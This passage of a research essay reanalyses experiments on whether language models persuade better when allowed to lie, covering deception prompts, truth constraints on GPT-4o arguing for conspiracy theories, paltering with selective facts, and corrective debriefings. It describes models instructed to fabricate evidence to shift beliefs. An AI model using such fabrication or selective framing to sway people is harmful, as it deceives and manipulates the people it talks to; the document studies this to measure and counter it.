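There is also a problem with the comparison group. The published statistics imply that the persuasion analysis included 3,609 people. Of these, 1,840 were in the deception group, which leaves about 1,770 who talked to a model with the information prompt, but the team had set aside only 961 people for the comparison group. The other 800 or so probably came from the main part of the experiment, where about that many people talked to the same model with the same prompt.

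Adding these people to the comparison group is reasonable in principle, because the team randomly assigned them too. But for about half of them, the model used reward modelling, which added 2.32 points on average among the open-source models. They make up roughly 400 of the 1,770 people in the comparison group, so the group's average would be about 0.5 points too high for a fair test. Without that increase, the effect of the deception prompt would be about −0.2 points rather than −0.73.

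Comparing only the 2,801 people whom the team set aside would avoid the problem. The standard error would rise to about 0.6, so if the estimate were −0.2, the interval would run from about −1.4 to 1.0. That interval would be weaker evidence against an advantage for lying than the published one. Reward modelling also makes models slightly less accurate, so the deception prompt may have lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points rather than 2.5. The difference would still be only 0.3 of a claim.

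### Why accuracy fell so little

Models can invent much more than this when they are allowed to. In the later experiments on conspiracy theories, two models got more than 80% of their claims wrong when arguing for a theory.

One possible reason for the difference is that the deception prompt called for fabrication only where it would persuade better than the truth. Most British political issues have plenty of real evidence for either side, so Llama may have been able to follow the prompt without fabricating. It may also have failed to follow the instruction some of the time. Outright refusals were probably rare, since the team had removed them from the conversations it used to train its open-source models to chat.

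The scoring could also miss some fabrications, because an invented figure close to the real one might score above 50 and count as accurate.

The model may instead have replaced accidental errors with deliberate ones. Suppose it made 2.5 mistakes per conversation under the information prompt, such as wrong dates and percentages. Under the deception prompt, it might have made only one such mistake and invented 1.75 claims to support its argument. The total would have risen by only 0.25 per conversation, but most of the false claims would now be lies meant to persuade. The experiment would then be a better test of lying than it appears from the accuracy figures. Someone could check by sorting the false claims in a sample of conversations into accidental errors and deliberate ones.

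### A test of permission to lie

According to the larger-set argument, permission to lie gives a persuader more messages to choose from. This result is more useful for testing that argument because the team randomly assigned permission to lie. The margin of error is about one point either way on a 0–100 scale, compared with about 10 points in a similar study of 33 people by Timm and colleagues.

On these issues, allowing this model to invent evidence made it at most about a point more persuasive. There is also no sign that lying put people off. Conversations were slightly longer with the deception prompt (6.7 messages from the model on average) than with the information prompt (6.4).

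The benefit could be small because true and false claims persuade equally and the model rarely ran short of true ones. It could also be small because some lies are very persuasive but Llama is bad at finding them. The team gave Llama no feedback on which fabrications worked, so a model that had learned from thousands of conversations in which it was free to lie might do better.

### How many people a stronger test would need

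Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real. For this, the standard error has to be no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for statistical significance, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.) The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so starting from the 3,609 people in this comparison:

people needed = 3,609 × (2.8 × 0.51 ÷ effect)²

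The table shows this formula's results for the deception prompt's effect, a change of a quarter of a claim, and for the 6.75 false claims in the average highly persuasive conversation.

| False claims replaced per conversation | Effect of each (points) | Total effect (points) | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | About 12 million |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | About 118,000 |
| 6.75 | 0.1 | 0.675 | About 16,000 |
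| 6.75 | 0.3 | 2.025 | About 1,800 |

If replacing a false claim with a true one changed persuasion by a tenth of a point, an experiment that replaced all 6.75 false claims would need about four and a half times as many participants as this one had to detect the effect. The three experiments in the 2025 study had more participants than that combined. But this experiment changed only a quarter of a claim on average, and no survey company could supply enough participants to detect the effect of so small a change.

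Changing more claims is therefore a much better use of money than recruiting more people. Replacing 27 times as many false claims makes the total effect 27 times as large, which cuts the number of people needed by a factor of 27², or 729. If each replacement had an effect of 0.3 points, as the regression on the third experiment suggests, 1,800 people would be enough to detect the total effect.

### Selective facts, exaggerations and fabrications

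Allen and colleagues changed the content directly instead of relying on a model to lie during a conversation. They used language models to write six kinds of article in advance. Each article had a positive or negative frame, and its content was selective facts, exaggerations or fabrications. The selective facts were factual statements from mainstream news coverage.

The cycle lane can illustrate the design. In the table, assume that the statements in the first row are true; the others are not.

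| Content | Positive frame | Negative frame |
|---|---|---|
| Selective facts | Injuries to cyclists fell by a fifth. | Building the lane held up traffic for three weeks. |
| Exaggerations | Injuries to cyclists fell by half. | Building the lane held up traffic for months. |
| Fabrications | No cyclist has had an accident since the lane opened. | An ambulance stuck in the roadworks arrived too late to save a man. |

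The slant has worked if readers of the positive articles end up favouring the lane more than readers of the negative ones. The experiment tests whether that gap grows as the content goes from selective facts to fabrications.

Allen and colleagues found that lies strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than selective facts did. They conclude that people can manipulate public opinion without falsehoods, and suggest that negativity and selective emphasis in accurate reporting may cause misperceptions.

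This experiment comes closest so far to a replacement comparison. Honest and lying writers argue for the same side of the same subject, and the honest ones may choose whatever facts help, unlike in the experiments on quizzes and conspiracy theories. The result of a replacement depends on which true claims are available, and Allen and colleagues handled this sensibly by taking their facts from real news coverage. They therefore compared lies with the sort of material that an honest but biased writer would have.

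They found that articles built on fabrications persuaded people no more than articles built on selective facts, which counts against the idea that liars have a large advantage. But the fabricated articles still had a large effect. If false claims added nothing, those articles should have moved people much less than the factual ones. The result therefore fits the equal-persuasion view best, and it suggests that deleting the fabrications from an article would weaken it, even though replacing them with selective facts would not.

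A fabricated article has a slant as well as false claims, and a hostile tone may turn readers against something regardless of the details. If tone accounted for most of the effect, the three kinds of content would be equally persuasive even if none of the claims mattered. Testing an article with the same tone but no specific claims would show how much of the effect comes from tone.

The articles could also differ in more than truth. The ambulance story is more vivid but less believable than three weeks of traffic jams. If vividness helps a fabrication and implausibility hurts it, the two effects could cancel out, and a better liar might write something both vivid and believable. The exaggerated articles help test this because they stay closer to the facts. If moderate lies were the most effective, these articles should have been more persuasive than the accurate ones.

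The strength of the "no larger" finding depends on the margin of error around the difference. Suppose selective facts moved opinion by 10 points. If the interval on the difference ran 4 points either side of zero, fabrications could still be 40% more persuasive. With an interval of one point either side, the finding would be strong evidence that the two are nearly equal.

This result may differ from that of Fay and colleagues, whose truthful messages persuaded readers better than their false ones, because the falsehoods were presented differently. An article that reads like news disguises false claims better than a message whose writer had no particular reason to be believable. Falsehoods may persuade less than facts when they are crude but about as well when they are competently written, in which case the liar's skill would matter more than the truth of the claims.

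### From articles to conversations

It is less clear whether the same holds when people can reply. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with language models to static 200-word messages written by the same models. GPT-4o's messages moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's messages moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and its conversations by 3.6 points more. An experiment with articles can't show whether false claims contribute to the conversations' additional effect.

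Lies may help a model persuade people more in a conversation than in an article. The writer of an article chooses facts before knowing who will read them. In a conversation, a participant may raise an objection that no published fact answers, such as how a proposed lane would affect deliveries to a particular bakery. A truthful model has to concede the point or change the subject, but a model that lies can invent a reassuring survey.

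But a participant can also ask where the survey came from, or notice that it contradicts something the model said earlier. In the puzzle experiments, Jones and colleagues found that right answers had an advantage over wrong ones only when people discussed them. Their fourth experiment also included human persuaders. The advantage was larger for them than for language models, and it was not statistically significant for the models alone. They suggest that the truth's advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. This evidence concerns true and false answers rather than true and false claims, but it gives some reason to expect that discussion exposes a human liar more readily than a model.

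Length also matters. A writer producing a few hundred words needs only a handful of good facts, and can find them in newspapers if the subject gets coverage. The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 study contained 22.5 claims. True facts chosen selectively might be as persuasive as fabrications for the first five claims but less persuasive by the twentieth, especially on an obscure issue or one where nearly all the evidence supports the other side.

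## What happens when a model may use only accurate claims

Honest persuaders are most likely to run short of good facts when nearly all the evidence supports the other side, as it does with most conspiracy theories. In their third experiment on promoting and debunking these theories, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue without lying, an instruction they call a *truth constraint*. The model became much more accurate and much less persuasive when it promoted a theory, while its debunking stayed about as persuasive as before. But in some conversations the model argued against a theory it was supposed to promote, so the loss of false claims explains only part of the drop in persuasiveness.

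### An instruction to be accurate

The 818 participants went through the same steps as in the earlier experiments. The researchers used the standard version of GPT-4o, as in their second experiment, but removed the prompt's permission to lie and invent evidence. They also told the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments", even if the conspiracy had never happened.

| | Second experiment (permission to lie) | Third experiment (truth constraint) |
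|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of bunking claims (out of 100) | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Bunking claims scoring below 40 | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Average accuracy of debunking claims (out of 100) | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| Debunking claims scoring below 40 | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Bunking effect (points, with 95% interval) | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 4.55 (2.51 to 6.58) |
| Debunking effect (points, with 95% interval) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 10.98 (8.70 to 13.3) |

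The bunking effect fell by 7.35 points, or 62%. Going by the two intervals, the true fall was probably between 4.8 and 9.9 points.

The rise in accuracy shows that GPT-4o could have avoided most of its earlier false claims without saying less. Conversations ran to about 1,250 words in both experiments, with 12.6 checkable claims about the theory in the second experiment and 12.0 in the third. A model under pressure to produce facts may make false claims because it says more, but most of the false bunking claims seem to have come from GPT-4o being allowed to lie.

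Because the number of claims hardly changed, the experiment is closer to a replacement comparison than a deletion comparison. However, the averages of 12.6 and 12.0 pool bunking and debunking, so they could hide a larger drop in bunking. If debunking conversations still had 12.6 claims, bunking conversations would have had 11.4. At the length-and-speed experiment's rate of 2.6 points per doubling of the claim count, that drop would reduce persuasion by about 0.4 points. The number of claims *supporting* the theory must have fallen further, since the model sometimes argued against it.

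The debunking results don't test whether accurate claims can replace false ones, because there were almost no false claims to replace. The truth constraint removed about one false claim for every eleven debunking conversations. Debunking stayed about as effective under the constraint, which suggests that the new prompt didn't make GPT-4o a worse persuader in general.

### Two reasons for the fall

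A separate language model judged from GPT-4o's first substantive reply whether it was following its instructions. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, or about 60, GPT-4o wasn't trying to persuade the participant that the theory was true, compared with about 3% in the second experiment. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues read them and found that GPT-4o often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts.

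We can use these figures to estimate what happened in the other 85.2% of conversations. If c is the average change in belief there, then:

0.852 × c + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

This gives c = 7.8 points, which is 66% of the 11.9 points in the second experiment. Costello and colleagues estimated that 64% remained when the model complied.

The fall from 11.9 to 7.8 points is then due to weaker arguments, and the fall from 7.8 to 4.55 to non-compliance. But the split depends on which cause we account for first, because a conversation where the model changes sides reduces the average effect more if the model would otherwise have argued well. It also depends on how we treat the 3% of conversations in the second experiment that were non-compliant. In the last two rows of the table, we assume that those also lowered belief by 14.4 points.

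| Method | Fall due to non-compliance (points) | Fall due to weaker arguments (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker arguments first | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Non-compliance first | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Weaker arguments first, allowing for the 3% | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Non-compliance first, allowing for the 3% | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Each cause accounts for roughly half of the fall, with perhaps a little more coming from weaker arguments.

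These figures are approximate because they combine averages that the researchers adjusted for people's initial belief with an average for the non-compliant conversations that they may not have adjusted. The non-compliant average is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 people. Its interval runs from a fall of 7.8 points to a fall of 21.0, so the compliant conversations could have raised belief by 6.7 to 9.0 points. By the method in the first row, non-compliance would then account for 29% to 60% of the total.

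A bigger worry is that the model may have changed sides later in some conversations rated compliant, because the rating depended only on its first substantive reply. Suppose it argued against the theory in a quarter of conversations instead of 15%, with the same effect on belief. The remaining conversations would then have raised belief by 10.9 points, only one point less than in the second experiment, so weaker arguments would explain very little. Rating every reply would show how often the model changed sides.

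Both causes help a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from promoting conspiracy theories, but someone who wants to mislead people can leave out the instruction to use only accurate claims. Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, not a robust safeguard. Only the part of the effect due to weaker arguments bears on whether false claims add persuasive force, because a model that argues against a theory is not making the same case without the false claims.

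### Persuading people with selected facts

When the model complied, it still raised belief in the theory by nearly 8 points, and most of its claims were accurate. About 0.7 claims per conversation scored below 40 for accuracy, which is probably too few to explain much of the effect. The rest of its case was mainly selective facts. Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead *paltering*.

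For example, a model limited to accurate claims could still argue that the Moon landing was a hoax. It could point out that the flag seems to ripple, that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and that NASA probably erased its original recordings of the first moonwalk, all of which is true. It would only have to leave out that broadcasters kept copies of the footage and that the flag moved because the astronauts were twisting the pole.

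A model can slant accurate claims by how it presents them as well as by which ones it chooses. *JANUS* (2026), a set of tests for how language models distort true information to serve a goal, draws on older research showing that people judge the same outcome differently depending on how someone describes it. The order of the arguments and the precision of the numbers also matter. A campaigner for the cycle lane could say that injuries fell by a fifth, by 20.4%, or from 49 to 39, and could put this first or last, without lowering their accuracy score.

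In the most accurate quarter of the truth-constrained bunking conversations, belief rose by 5.1 points, compared with 10.7 and 11.5 points in the most accurate quarters of the first two experiments. This large gap is odd because the claims in all three groups were highly accurate.

Non-compliance may also explain this result. A model that argues against a false theory will mostly make accurate claims, so non-compliant conversations were probably more likely than others to be in the most accurate quarter. If they made up a quarter of that group and lowered belief by 14.4 points, the other conversations in it would have raised belief by 11.6 points, about the same as in the second experiment. Alternatively, the most accurate conversations in the second experiment may have been about theories with unusually good evidence, such as those about real cover-ups.

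The figures also depend on which claims the researchers count. In the earlier version of their paper, they averaged over a wider range of statements, and the increases in the most accurate quarter were 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points. Belief rose in every case, so accurate claims can make people more confident in theories that are nearly always false. It is harder to tell from these groups how much less persuasive accurate claims are than lies, because the researchers did not randomly assign which conversations would be accurate.

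### What else could have weakened the arguments

If the bunking conversations had about as many claims as the pooled averages suggest, the truth constraint reduced the number of false claims from about 2.9 to 0.7 per conversation. Weaker arguments reduced persuasion by about 4.1 points, or 1.9 points for each of the 2.2 false claims removed. Even if all the persuasion in the second experiment came from claims, the average claim added only 0.9 points. For the removal of false claims to explain the whole loss, each one would have to be about twice as persuasive as the average claim, and the true claim that replaced it would have to add nothing.

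Some lies may be that powerful. An invented document that seems to prove the plot is more persuasive than another suspicious detail. But the constraint probably changed more than 2.2 claims. Average accuracy rose by 18.1 points, and the drop in the share of false claims would explain only 16.9 of those points even if every removed false claim had scored 0 and its replacement 100. The model almost certainly made its half-true claims more accurate as well, and a half-true claim may be less persuasive when stated correctly.

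The instruction could also have changed the model's tone. A model that has to be truthful may write that some researchers *suspect* a cover-up, where a model with permission to lie would write that they proved one. It may also add the official explanation for balance. If the model had become more hesitant about everything, its debunking should also have become less persuasive, and it didn't clearly do so. But a truthful model has far more reason to hedge when it promotes a false theory than when it argues against one. If hedging made the messages less persuasive, then false claims persuade partly because of the confident tone that comes with them, and a count of false claims wouldn't measure this effect.

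A more basic problem with comparing the two experiments is that the researchers recruited separate groups of people for them, so participants were not randomly assigned to the truthful model. Participants in the third experiment were younger, with an average age of 48.0 against 58.9. The researchers also did not preregister this experiment separately by publishing an analysis plan before they collected the data.

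If the younger group were generally harder to persuade, both the bunking and debunking effects should have fallen. The debunking effect did fall by 1.9 points, though this could easily be due to chance. Subtracting it from the fall in the bunking effect leaves 5.4 points, with an interval from about 1.4 to 9.5, so a general difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The subtraction can't remove a difference that affects only bunking. For example, younger people might be more suspicious of a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory.

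Looking only at compliant conversations creates another bias. The truthful model probably argued more readily for theories with some real evidence behind them, so the 7.8 points may come from an easier set of theories than the 11.9. In the extreme case, if the hardest 14.8% of theories in the second experiment had not changed anyone's belief, the others would have raised belief by 14.0 points. Weaker arguments would then have reduced the effect by 6.1 points instead of 4.1, and 56% of the standard effect would have remained.

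Costello and colleagues tried to deal with this by generating the model's opening reply for both sides of each theory. They could then compare compliant bunking conversations with debunking conversations about theories that the model would also have been willing to promote. In the earlier version of the paper, truthful bunking was still 3.2 points less persuasive than truthful debunking in this comparison (interval 0.2 to 6.1). The comparison has the advantage of staying within a single experiment, and it shows that the side with the truth is more persuasive when both sides have to be honest. It can't show how much the other side would gain by lying.

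### Political issues and false conspiracies

On political issues, by contrast, neither Allen and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were more persuasive than true ones.

One explanation is that replacing a false claim with a true one makes a message only slightly less persuasive when there are plenty of good true claims, but weakens it more when the conclusion is false. Most political positions have serious arguments for them. The positions in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders may have had especially good ones, because the researchers let the elite debaters vote for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively.

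The best evidence that true claims are plentiful in politics comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Their chatbot used the information prompt, which had made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o so inaccurate that only 62% of its claims scored above 50. With a newer model, 95.7% of claims scored above 50, even though nobody had told the model to be truthful. Accuracy was above 90% on 55 of the 60 issues and 83.5% on the worst one. About half of the claims that didn't score above 50 were borderline, with a score of exactly 50.

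Among the participants who saw no label or warning, the chatbot made about 8 claims per conversation, 0.3 of them inaccurate, and support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. Even if each inaccurate claim had added 1.9 points, as in the calculation for conspiracy theories, they would account for only 0.6 of the 12.6 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that inaccurate claims were not the main cause of the persuasion, which seems right. The issues included 27 that lean Conservative and 23 that lean Labour, so accurate claims were available for both parties' positions.

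This doesn't prove that a model can avoid false claims without becoming less persuasive on political issues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group that talked to a model that made false claims, and such a model might have been even more persuasive. They also chose issues on which persuasion had worked well before, and these may be the issues with the best evidence. When few facts support a position, even a newer model might be able to offer only weak arguments or false ones.

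A model that is debunking, unlike one that is bunking, has most of the evidence on its side. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument, but not with rapport or storytelling. Participants' own explanations of what had persuaded them were consistent with this. A model with the evidence on its side has little need to lie, which is presumably why GPT-4o made so few false claims when debunking, even though it was allowed to.

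The puzzles that Jones and colleagues used were at the other extreme, because a wrong answer to a physics question has very few facts in its favour. Models defending wrong answers used misleading but true statements less often than outright falsehoods. Even with permission to lie, they had difficulty defending some wrong answers coherently.

This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly. In the truth-constrained experiment, the model still made about 12 claims per conversation, so it didn't run out of true things to say about conspiracy theories. Any shortage was of *strong* true claims, which is harder to measure. One test would be whether the truth constraint reduced the model's persuasiveness less on theories with more real evidence behind them. For instance, the model could cite real government secrecy in support of some theories about the Kennedy assassination, but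 it would have almost no real evidence to cite for a flat Earth.

The contrast could also come from the kind of conclusion being argued for. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and a single piece of evidence could settle it. Support for a policy depends partly on values, so even an ideal invented statistic may fail to persuade many people. False claims might therefore be more useful for promoting conspiracy theories than policies, even if the true evidence for both were equally good.

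The contrast may also be smaller than it seems, because the experiments changed the number of false claims by very different amounts. The deception prompt in the 2025 political experiments added about a quarter of a false claim per conversation. If each false claim there also added 1.9 points more than a true one, the prompt would have raised persuasion by about 0.5 points. The published interval, which ends at 0.28, just excludes this, but the fairer comparison group would give an interval reaching about 1.0. These results therefore can't rule out that false claims are as useful in politics as they seem to be for conspiracy theories. The comparison by Allen and colleagues is better evidence against this, because they changed the content of whole articles.

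### Filtering claims before people read them

A cleaner experiment would edit the persuading model's messages without changing the model itself. The model would be allowed to lie, and a second system would check its replies before participants saw them. Some participants would see the original replies, others would see them with the false claims removed, and others would see them with each false claim replaced by a true one for the same side. The model would have no reason to change sides, and its tone would stay much the same. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

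The filter would be awkward to run during a live conversation. Checking claims against the web takes time, and slower replies may be less persuasive, so every group would need the same delay. A participant might also ask about a claim that the filter had changed, so the model would need a record of what that person had read.

Written messages would avoid most of these problems. In a second experiment for *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and found that a single message tailored to the participant's reasons reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as a conversation did. If the same is true of messages that promote a theory, researchers could have a model write a message for each participant, spend several days checking and editing it themselves, and then invite the participant back to read it. They could also record how often they couldn't find a true claim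 to replace a false one, which would directly measure the shortage of good evidence.

Such an experiment would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the original and the rewritten messages, or about 1,000 per group for a 2-point difference. These estimates assume that results would vary as much as they did in the second bunking experiment.

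## What happens when false claims are corrected afterwards

A filter would stop false claims before anyone read them, but a correction usually arrives after the reader has formed an impression, so the outcomes can differ. In the cycle lane example, a resident who learns that the sales figure was false may start to doubt the campaigner's other claims, and may also see the flat sales as an argument against the lane. But some of the good impression may remain after the correction.

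The difference between people who get a correction and people who don't measures the correction's effect, which can be larger or smaller than the false claim's effect.

### The corrective conversations

The most relevant evidence on chatbots comes from the debriefings at the end of the experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues had deliberately exposed people in the bunking group to false claims, so they corrected everyone in that group afterwards. Participants first read a notice that the AI may have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o. The researchers gave it the whole earlier conversation, including the first model's instructions, and told it to identify and rebut each false claim. Finally, participants rated their belief in the theory for a third time.

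| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief after bunking (points) | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Further change after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first one for people's initial belief.)

The participant who had gone from 49% to 99% confident about chemtrails ended at 10%. On average, people finished the experiment believing the theory less than they had at the start, and neither fall below the starting level is likely to be due to chance. Costello and colleagues conclude that people can be talked out of beliefs that a chatbot has talked them into, at least straight away. This is encouraging for anyone designing a debriefing, but it does not show how much the false claims had contributed to the original persuasion.

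### A correction larger than the effect

In the first experiment, 26.5% of the bunking claims were false. If every claim had contributed equally to the 13.6-point bunking effect, the false ones would account for about 3.6 points, and the correction removed more than five times that. Even if the false claims had produced the whole effect, cancelling them would only have returned people to where they started, so the last 5.8 points of the reduction must have come from something else.

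The most obvious possible explanation is that the corrections introduce new arguments. Conspiracy theories are nearly always false, so a model told to rebut every false claim about one will probably argue against the theory itself, much as a debunking model does. In the chemtrail conversation, for example, GPT-4o explained that the trails in the sky are contrails.

The debunking group in each experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the fall in belief this could explain. Debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second, among people who had not just heard the case for the theory. If the corrective conversation worked equally well, it would account for 63% of the 19.2-point fall in the first experiment and 84% of the 15.4-point fall in the second. It may have worked better, since people who had just been through bunking started with higher belief.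 If debunking removes a fixed share of belief rather than a fixed number of points, it would account for about 15 points of the fall in the first experiment and all of the fall in the second.

That leaves between 4 and 7 points in the first experiment, and between 0 and 2.5 in the second, to be explained by the notice and any other factors. These estimates assume that a corrective conversation is as persuasive as a debunking one, which nobody has tested. It might be less persuasive because the corrector had a narrower task, or more persuasive because the corrector could see exactly which arguments the participant had heard.

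Some of the remainder could be politeness, since a person who has just confirmed that an AI probably misled them may feel they ought to lower their rating. Costello and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in online experiments seldom adjust their answers to please the researchers, though a signed acknowledgement is a stronger hint than most about which answer the researchers expect.

### What a warning does without a rebuttal

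Telling people about a chatbot's purpose can reduce its influence even if nobody rebuts its claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned participants to see no label, a label identifying the chatbot as AI, or the same label plus the chatbot's instructions. The instructions showed which position it would argue for, how it would argue, and that it was supposed to hide its goal.

The AI label made no difference. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points with it and 12.6 without it, but by only 6.3 points when people were shown the instructions. That last group argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, although the chatbot was identical in all three groups. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar reduction across two experiments with 3,208 people, in which warnings about AI persuasion reduced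 the persuasive effect by 48% (interval 37% to 60%).

People who saw the instructions were not told that any particular claim was false, so they were probably discounting the chatbot's whole case, including its true claims. The notice in the conspiracy experiments could have had the same effect. About three-quarters of the bunking claims there were not labelled false, so a correction that affected only the false ones should have left much of the persuasive effect in place. If the notice made people reject everything the AI had told them, the true claims would have lost their effect too.

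Warnings don't always have this effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the model would try to change their minds, and it still debunked their theories about as well as before. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to earlier research on advertising, in which disclosure matters mainly when it tells people something they hadn't already worked out. Someone whose chatbot is disputing their theory can already tell that it is trying to persuade them. But learning that a friendly and apparently well-informed chatbot was allowed to lie does tell people something new, and is probably worse than learning that it had an agenda.

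The timing also differs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the instructions before the chat, so participants could be on their guard as they read. A notice shown afterwards has to undo an impression people have already formed, and they may no longer remember which of their reasons came from the chatbot.

### Correcting the debunkers

In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the corrective conversation to the debunking group as well. The conversation again reversed the effect of bunking, but the effect of debunking remained.

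This is evidence against the idea that any correction makes people discard whatever an AI has just told them. If it did, belief in the theories should have risen again in the debunking group. But the test is weaker than it seems, because the correcting model was not neutral. It could point out a mistake in the debunking model's argument and still agree that the theory was false, perhaps adding better reasons. That agreement could hide any loss of trust in the debunking model.

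A more revealing test would have a corrector rebut false claims made for a *true* conclusion, without saying whether the conclusion was true. If people then abandoned the conclusion, the correction would have done them more harm than the false claims.

### Groups that would separate the explanations

Researchers design debriefings to leave nobody misled, so they include everything that might help. This is responsible, but it makes debriefings poor experiments. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of a social chatbot that made false statements, ended with a list of the inaccurate statements, a correction that put the truth before and after each falsehood, educational materials, and a chance to ask the experimenters questions. No one could tell from this debriefing which part worked.

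To find out, researchers could take people who had the same bunking conversation, randomly assign each to one of five groups, then ask everyone to rate the theory again.

| What happens after bunking | What it would measure, compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| A chat about something unrelated | (The comparison group) |
| The notice alone | The effect of learning that the AI may have lied |
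| A rebuttal of the false claims, without the notice | The effect of the counterarguments |
| The notice and the rebuttal | Whether the two work better together |
| A rebuttal of the *true* claims, without the notice | Whether arguing back works just as well when the claim was true |

The last group matters most for the question of false claims. A model could answer the true claim that the flag seems to ripple by explaining that the astronauts were twisting the pole. If that lowered belief in the Moon hoax as much as exposing an invented document did, the corrections in the published experiments would have worked mainly because they were good arguments, rather than because the original claims were false.

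It is difficult to rebut false claims without disclosing the deception, because a model that writes "that document does not exist" more or less reveals that somebody lied. Researchers could present the rebuttals as an ordinary article about the theory that doesn't mention the earlier conversation. Disclosing the deception without rebutting the claims is easier. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested something close to this with 2,012 people who had chosen a book with an AI's help. The researchers told them which products were sponsored, then asked again whether they wanted to keep the book or take a cash bonus.

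The researchers could easily debrief the unrelated-chat group after the last rating so that they don't leave with their false beliefs intact. If people's responses to the correction vary as much as they did in the first experiment, the study would need about 380 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. That is about 1,900 people across all five groups, fewer than half the number who took part in the four conspiracy experiments.

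Existing data from the truth-constrained experiment could also help explain why belief fell. The bunking group in that experiment went through the same debriefing, although the model had made less than one clearly false claim per conversation. If the group's belief fell as far below its starting level as in the first two experiments, correcting false claims can't be the main reason for the fall.

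A better experiment would also delay the third rating, which participants gave immediately after the corrective conversation, when the rebuttals were fresh. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs with misleading captions. A fact-checking chatbot slightly improved their ability to tell true from false at the time, but a week later, without its help, they did no better than the control group. That experiment tested a skill rather than memory of a particular correction, so the corrections to conspiracy beliefs may well last longer.

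### When the belief goes and the attitude stays

In most research on human misinformation, corrections reduce belief in false claims too little rather than too much. *Would I lie to you?* explains that belief in a false claim usually falls after a correction but stays higher than if the person had never seen the claim. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

Correcting a false claim can eliminate belief in it without eliminating its effect on attitudes. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments on negative political information. In one, which *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes in more detail, some people read an article with a false claim about a candidate followed by a correction, others read it without the correction, and a third group saw neither the claim nor the correction. The correction eliminated belief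 in the claim, but people who read both still rated the candidate lower than people who saw neither.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. They showed people mock social media posts about fictional politicians. For some politicians, one post made an accusation of misconduct and a second post refuted it. In the two experiments, with 437 and 517 people, participants rated these cleared politicians 0.56 and 0.50 standard deviations lower than politicians who had not been accused. If the differences were roughly bell-shaped, about 70% of people rated the cleared politicians lower. The effect was about half as large two days later (0.27), and it remained among people who correctly remembered both posts.

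Not every study finds this. In an experiment in *Did he or didn't he?*, people read that a student had slapped his girlfriend, then learned that he hadn't. They fully revised their impression of him.

The other well-known result looks similar but has a different explanation. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) tested a fact-check of Donald Trump's 2016 convention speech. Trump had suggested that crime was rising steeply, but FBI figures showed a long decline. They recruited 1,203 people through a polling company and 2,983 through an online work platform. The table gives the averages for Trump supporters in the polling sample, with the ratings of Trump calculated from the published regression.

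| What Trump supporters read | Belief that crime had risen (1–5) | Rating of Trump (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| An article about birdwatching | 4.17 | 3.92 |
| Trump's claim | 4.17 | 4.02 |
| The claim and a fact-check | 3.31 | 3.91 |
| The claim, a fact-check, and a denial by Trump's campaign chairman | 3.62 | 4.03 |

The fact-check changed what Trump's supporters believed about crime but made no clear difference to how they felt about Trump, though the data could still fit a fall of up to 0.37 points in his rating. In a second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, a fact-check corrected beliefs about unemployment but had no detectable effect on how people planned to vote five days later.

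The first two rows show that Trump's claim hadn't raised his supporters' belief that crime was up. The fact-check still lowered that belief by 0.86 points, or about 21 points on a 0–100 scale, so the whole drop came from the information in the correction. A researcher who had only the second and third rows might easily have concluded that the claim had been very persuasive. The conspiracy experiments have much the same problem, because no group in them heard the case for the theory without its false claims.

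### What a lasting attitude implies about its cause

When people accept a correction but keep their attitude, only a comparison with a group that never saw the false claim can show whether the claim influenced that attitude. Trump's supporters rated him about the same whether or not they had read the claim, so it did not explain their attitude after the correction. In Thorson's study, the false claim lowered the candidate's rating, and the correction failed to restore it even though people accepted it.

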